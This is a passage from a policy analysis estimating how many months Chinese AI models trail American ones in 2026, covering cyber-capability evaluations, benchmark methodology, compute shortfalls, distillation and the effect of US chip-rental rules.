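The largest measured gap is in writing software exploits. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome and awards points for each stage of an attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, both far below the strongest US models. K3 never reached the last stage, running its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

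The two institutes also had models attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the strongest US models to step 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best US models did so six and seven times.

The network attack is a kind of time-horizon measurement with a single task. On this 20-hour task, K3 succeeded 10% of the time and the leaders 60% to 70%, so the leaders' 50% time horizon on it was above 20 hours and K3's was below. scaling01 estimates that software time horizons double about every four months. At that pace, a follower seven months behind has a horizon 3.4 times shorter, so when the leader can do 16-hour tasks, the follower can do tasks of just under five hours. When horizons doubled every seven months, the same lag would have left the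 follower with half the leader's horizon, so a constant lag now means a bigger difference in what the models can do.

Hacking tests are a poor guide to the overall gap. The institutes turned off the US models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help with an attack than the scores suggest. Moonshot deliberately limited its upgraded Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). The model still scored 64% on Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity index, up from 41% for K3, so one security test may reveal little about another. A low score on exploits could reflect a shortage of chips, a lack of suitable training data or the developer's decision to limit the model.

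### Weak points in CAISI's measurements

To make the comparison fairer, CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, ran the models with their developers' recommended settings, and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on a set of science questions. But its evaluation still has several weaknesses, some of which CAISI lists itself.

CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because it uses different instructions, agent software and token limits. It allowed 500,000 tokens on that test and a million on PortBench and the hacking test, counting some kinds of token more heavily than others. A tight limit hurts models that need many tokens to reach an answer, and scaling01 thinks Chinese models need more. But the UK institute found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a looser limit might have widened the gap.

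CAISI also tested V4 Pro on only part of the hacking benchmark and estimated its results on the rest. That benchmark was the only hacking test, and hacking counted for a fifth of the overall result. The mathematics tests, which counted for another fifth, barely separate the models, so much of the measured gap must come from a few hard tests. Two of these are not public, which protects them from contamination but stops outsiders from checking them.

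The statistical model assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well, and the scores could shift if some tasks do this better than others. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, so it has some interest in finding that Chinese models are behind. Its results for GLM-5.2 don't look biased in that way, since its lag estimates of four and six months are within DeepSeek's own range for V4.

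On balance, the evidence supports a lag of about four to eight months for general ability in 2026. It is shorter in everyday coding and longer in science, hard mathematics and exploits.

### The compute shortfall that the lag implies

The lag rule can run backwards, from the months to the compute ratio r:

r = 14^(lag in years) if both sides use the same algorithms

r = 4^(lag in years) if the follower has to find its own

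| Lag | r with shared algorithms | r with own algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 7 months | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| 8 months | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| 14 months | 22 | 5.0 |

So a seven-month lag is what one would expect from a lab with about a fifth of the leader's compute if it has the leader's algorithms, or nearly half if it doesn't. Chinese labs seem to have much less than that. The next table takes four estimates of the real shortfall and works out the lag each should cause:

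| Comparison | r | Expected lag, shared algorithms | Expected lag, own algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute in China against the rest of the world (ChinaTalk) | 7.5 | 9 months | 17 months |
| Compute spending in 2025, MiniMax and Z.ai together against Anthropic (Ho) | over 10 | over 10 months | over 20 months |
| Training compute, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking against GPT-5 (Epoch AI) | 16 | 13 months | 24 months |
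| R&D compute spending, Z.ai against OpenAI in 2024 | 23 | 14 months | 27 months |

Every estimate gives a longer lag than the measured average of seven months. If Chinese labs have the leader's algorithms, they must get 1.6 to 5 times as much capability from their compute as the rule predicts to stay that close. Without those algorithms, they would need to get 3 to 10 times as much. That is hard to believe, so the algorithms probably reach them fairly quickly.

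All four ratios are uncertain. The GPT-5 figure is one of Epoch AI's most speculative, and the figure for Z.ai's spending leaves out servers it owns. Individual models can also break the rule. Grok 3 used nearly 90 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-R1 and came out a month later, but the two have almost the same score. This is probably mostly because R1 was trained to reason at length, though Ho also thinks Grok 3 was inefficient for its size.

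Changes over time are a better guide than any one pair of models. In January 2025, R1 scored 139 after about 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP of training. In November, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 after about 4.2 × 10^24. Better methods and data thus raised the score of Chinese models by six points in under ten months, with almost no increase in training compute. Over the same months, the best American score rose twice as much, from about 142 to 154, and the gap tripled to about nine points. We would expect this pattern if Chinese labs were keeping up in methods but not in chips.

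The gap narrowed again in 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than earlier Chinese models, and Nvidia chips in foreign data centres were decisive for its development, according to a report by The Information relayed in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). The lag shrank when a Chinese lab got more compute. This is the most direct evidence that hardware affects the lag, but it rests on only two changes in the gap, and distillation also grew in 2026.

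### What else shortens the lag

Distillation probably explains much of why the gap is smaller than expected. SCSP reports that Anthropic has attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies, 28.8 million of them to Alibaba. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of six Chinese firms' development strategy and say that it significantly shortens development.

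If distillation saves several times the compute, as Ho guesses, that alone would be enough to explain why the lag is seven months and not 10 to 14. But the biggest narrowing on Epoch AI's index came between September 2023 and January 2025, and the agencies date the extraction of American models' answers only from late 2024 or somewhat earlier, which suggests that distillation was not the only cause. SCSP itself warns that converging scores can't distinguish Chinese engineering from copying. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress distillation, and it did so in July 2026 when it called for tighter export controls (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

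Rented, smuggled and stockpiled chips make the shortfall smaller than Chinese chip production suggests. ChinaTalk's total already includes these chips, so they don't explain why the lag is shorter than you would expect from ChinaTalk's ratio. Chinese labs can also skip some experiments by using published research.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate American-derived capability from homegrown capability, which comes from China's own compute, talent and data. They count distillation, smuggled chips, training environments bought from US suppliers, espionage and returning staff as American-derived. They want to know how quickly Chinese labs would catch up if US companies slowed down. Today's lag is a poor guide to that, because a lab that relies on copying would slow down soon after the leader did.

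### What lengthens it for other reasons

Some of the lag would remain even if Chinese labs could buy any chip they wanted, because they also have less money. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, and its market value was $7 billion when it listed in January 2026, according to CAISI. Its R&D compute already cost about twice its revenue, so it could not have spent billions like OpenAI even without export controls. By July its market value had risen to about $65 billion. If Z.ai stays behind now that investors will back it, lack of money will explain less of the lag.

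Followers also start late. Ho allows a follower three months to train its own version of a new model, which would make up nearly half of a seven-month lag even if the follower's chips were as good as the leader's.

European and American labs with unrestricted access to Nvidia chips provide a rough check on how much of the lag hardware explains. Mistral, a French developer, released its Medium 3 model in May 2025, and Epoch AI gives it 135 points, against 139 for Alibaba's Qwen3, released the week before. The comparison is loose because Medium 3 was not the largest model Mistral could have built. Google is one of the biggest owners of AI chips in the world, yet in July 2026 scaling01 found it behind the Chinese labs on the Artificial Analysis index, so plenty of compute is not enough on its own.

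The seven-month lag can't be divided into a hardware share and a remainder. A chip shortage on this scale should cause a lag of nine months or more, and late starts should add to it, but copying takes several months off. Each of these effects is larger and less certain than the net lag.

### What hides part of the lag

All these measurements compare models that the public, or at least a tester, can use. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. By scaling01's trend line, Chinese models would match Mythos 11 months after the announcement, or a little over 12 months after that February date. Scaling01 adds that American labs do more safety testing, which might delay their releases by another month.

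American labs may also hold back their strongest models for longer as the models become more dangerous, which would shrink the public gap while the real one grew. Chinese labs could have unreleased models too, but they have fewer reasons to wait because they compete mainly on openness and price. Unreleased models therefore probably add one to a few months to the American lead.

### The tightening of November 2026

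Two of the supports described above weakened in the autumn of 2026. The US rule on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November, and OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation. In September, Anthropic reported intercepting nearly 200 million exchanges that it linked to suspected distillation campaigns, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Two days before the rental rule took effect, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) noted that distillation could undercut the chip controls.

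Early signs of delay come from unnamed insiders. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), it missed that date partly because of better safeguards against distillation, and the rental rule could push the release from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs like one three or four times its size. If Moonshot loses all its foreign compute, it expects the time between major models to grow from six months to a year or more, which would delay Kimi K4 until around the middle of 2027.

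Chinese labs are already adapting. According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models, is trying harder to rent chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. It has also cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips.

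The most specific forecast is from DeepSeek's own researchers, who estimated in October that losing distillation completely would increase their lag from between three and six months to nine months, The News International reports. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper limit. By the lag rule, an extra three to six months corresponds to a factor of 1.9 to 3.7 in effective compute, which agrees well with Ho's guess of several times. However, the estimate reached the press through anonymous sources, and DeepSeek is under scrutiny, so it may have reasons to play down or exaggerate its dependence on American models.

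The rental rule alone should matter less for China as a whole. Losing every rented chip would cut ChinaTalk's total for China from 2.8 million H100-equivalents to 1.8 million, a factor of 1.6. Under the lag rule, that adds two months, or four if the labs have to find their own algorithms. Moonshot would lose far more than the average because it trains on rented chips. The lag rule predicts a six-month slip for a lab that loses nearly three-quarters of its compute. Adding the national figure to DeepSeek's forecast gives a lag of about 11 months.

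Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations credits US controls with part of the seven-month lead and argues that closing every loophole, including the sale of chipmaking tools, would extend it to years. A two-year lead would require 196 times the compute of Chinese labs if both sides shared algorithms, but only 16 times if Chinese labs had to find their own, and some of them already face a compute gap that large. His forecast therefore depends less on chips than on whether American methods stop reaching China, and chip controls don't keep them from spreading through papers, returning staff or open models.

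In April 2026, Ho thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, and quoted Tang Jie of Z.ai saying that it might be widening. By scaling01's calculation, July trend lines on the Artificial Analysis index showed Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, while the trend lines on Epoch AI's index never crossed.

Different outcomes in 2027 would favour different explanations:

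- **Hardware sets the lag.** Moonshot should slip much more than Z.ai, which has chips of its own. The effect should grow through the year, as labs run out of models they trained on rented chips. It should also be largest in hard science and mathematics, where Chinese models are already weakest.
- **Distillation sets the lag.** All the labs that copied OpenAI and Anthropic should slip at about the same time, starting with the models due this winter. They should lose most ground in coding and agent work, which the copied answers taught them.
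- **Chinese labs can manage without either.** Models released by the middle of 2027 should still be four to eight months behind on private tests, even if the labs lose most of their access to American chips and models.

Other changes will make the result harder to interpret. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February to get a licence, and some will succeed. Beijing could let in the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which would replace more than half of the rented compute. Faster research at American labs could widen the lag regardless of the controls. A late release also doesn't necessarily mean a longer lag, since a model released three months late may be three months better. The clearest evidence would be results for two or three Chinese flagship models on the same private benchmarks that CAISI used in 2026.
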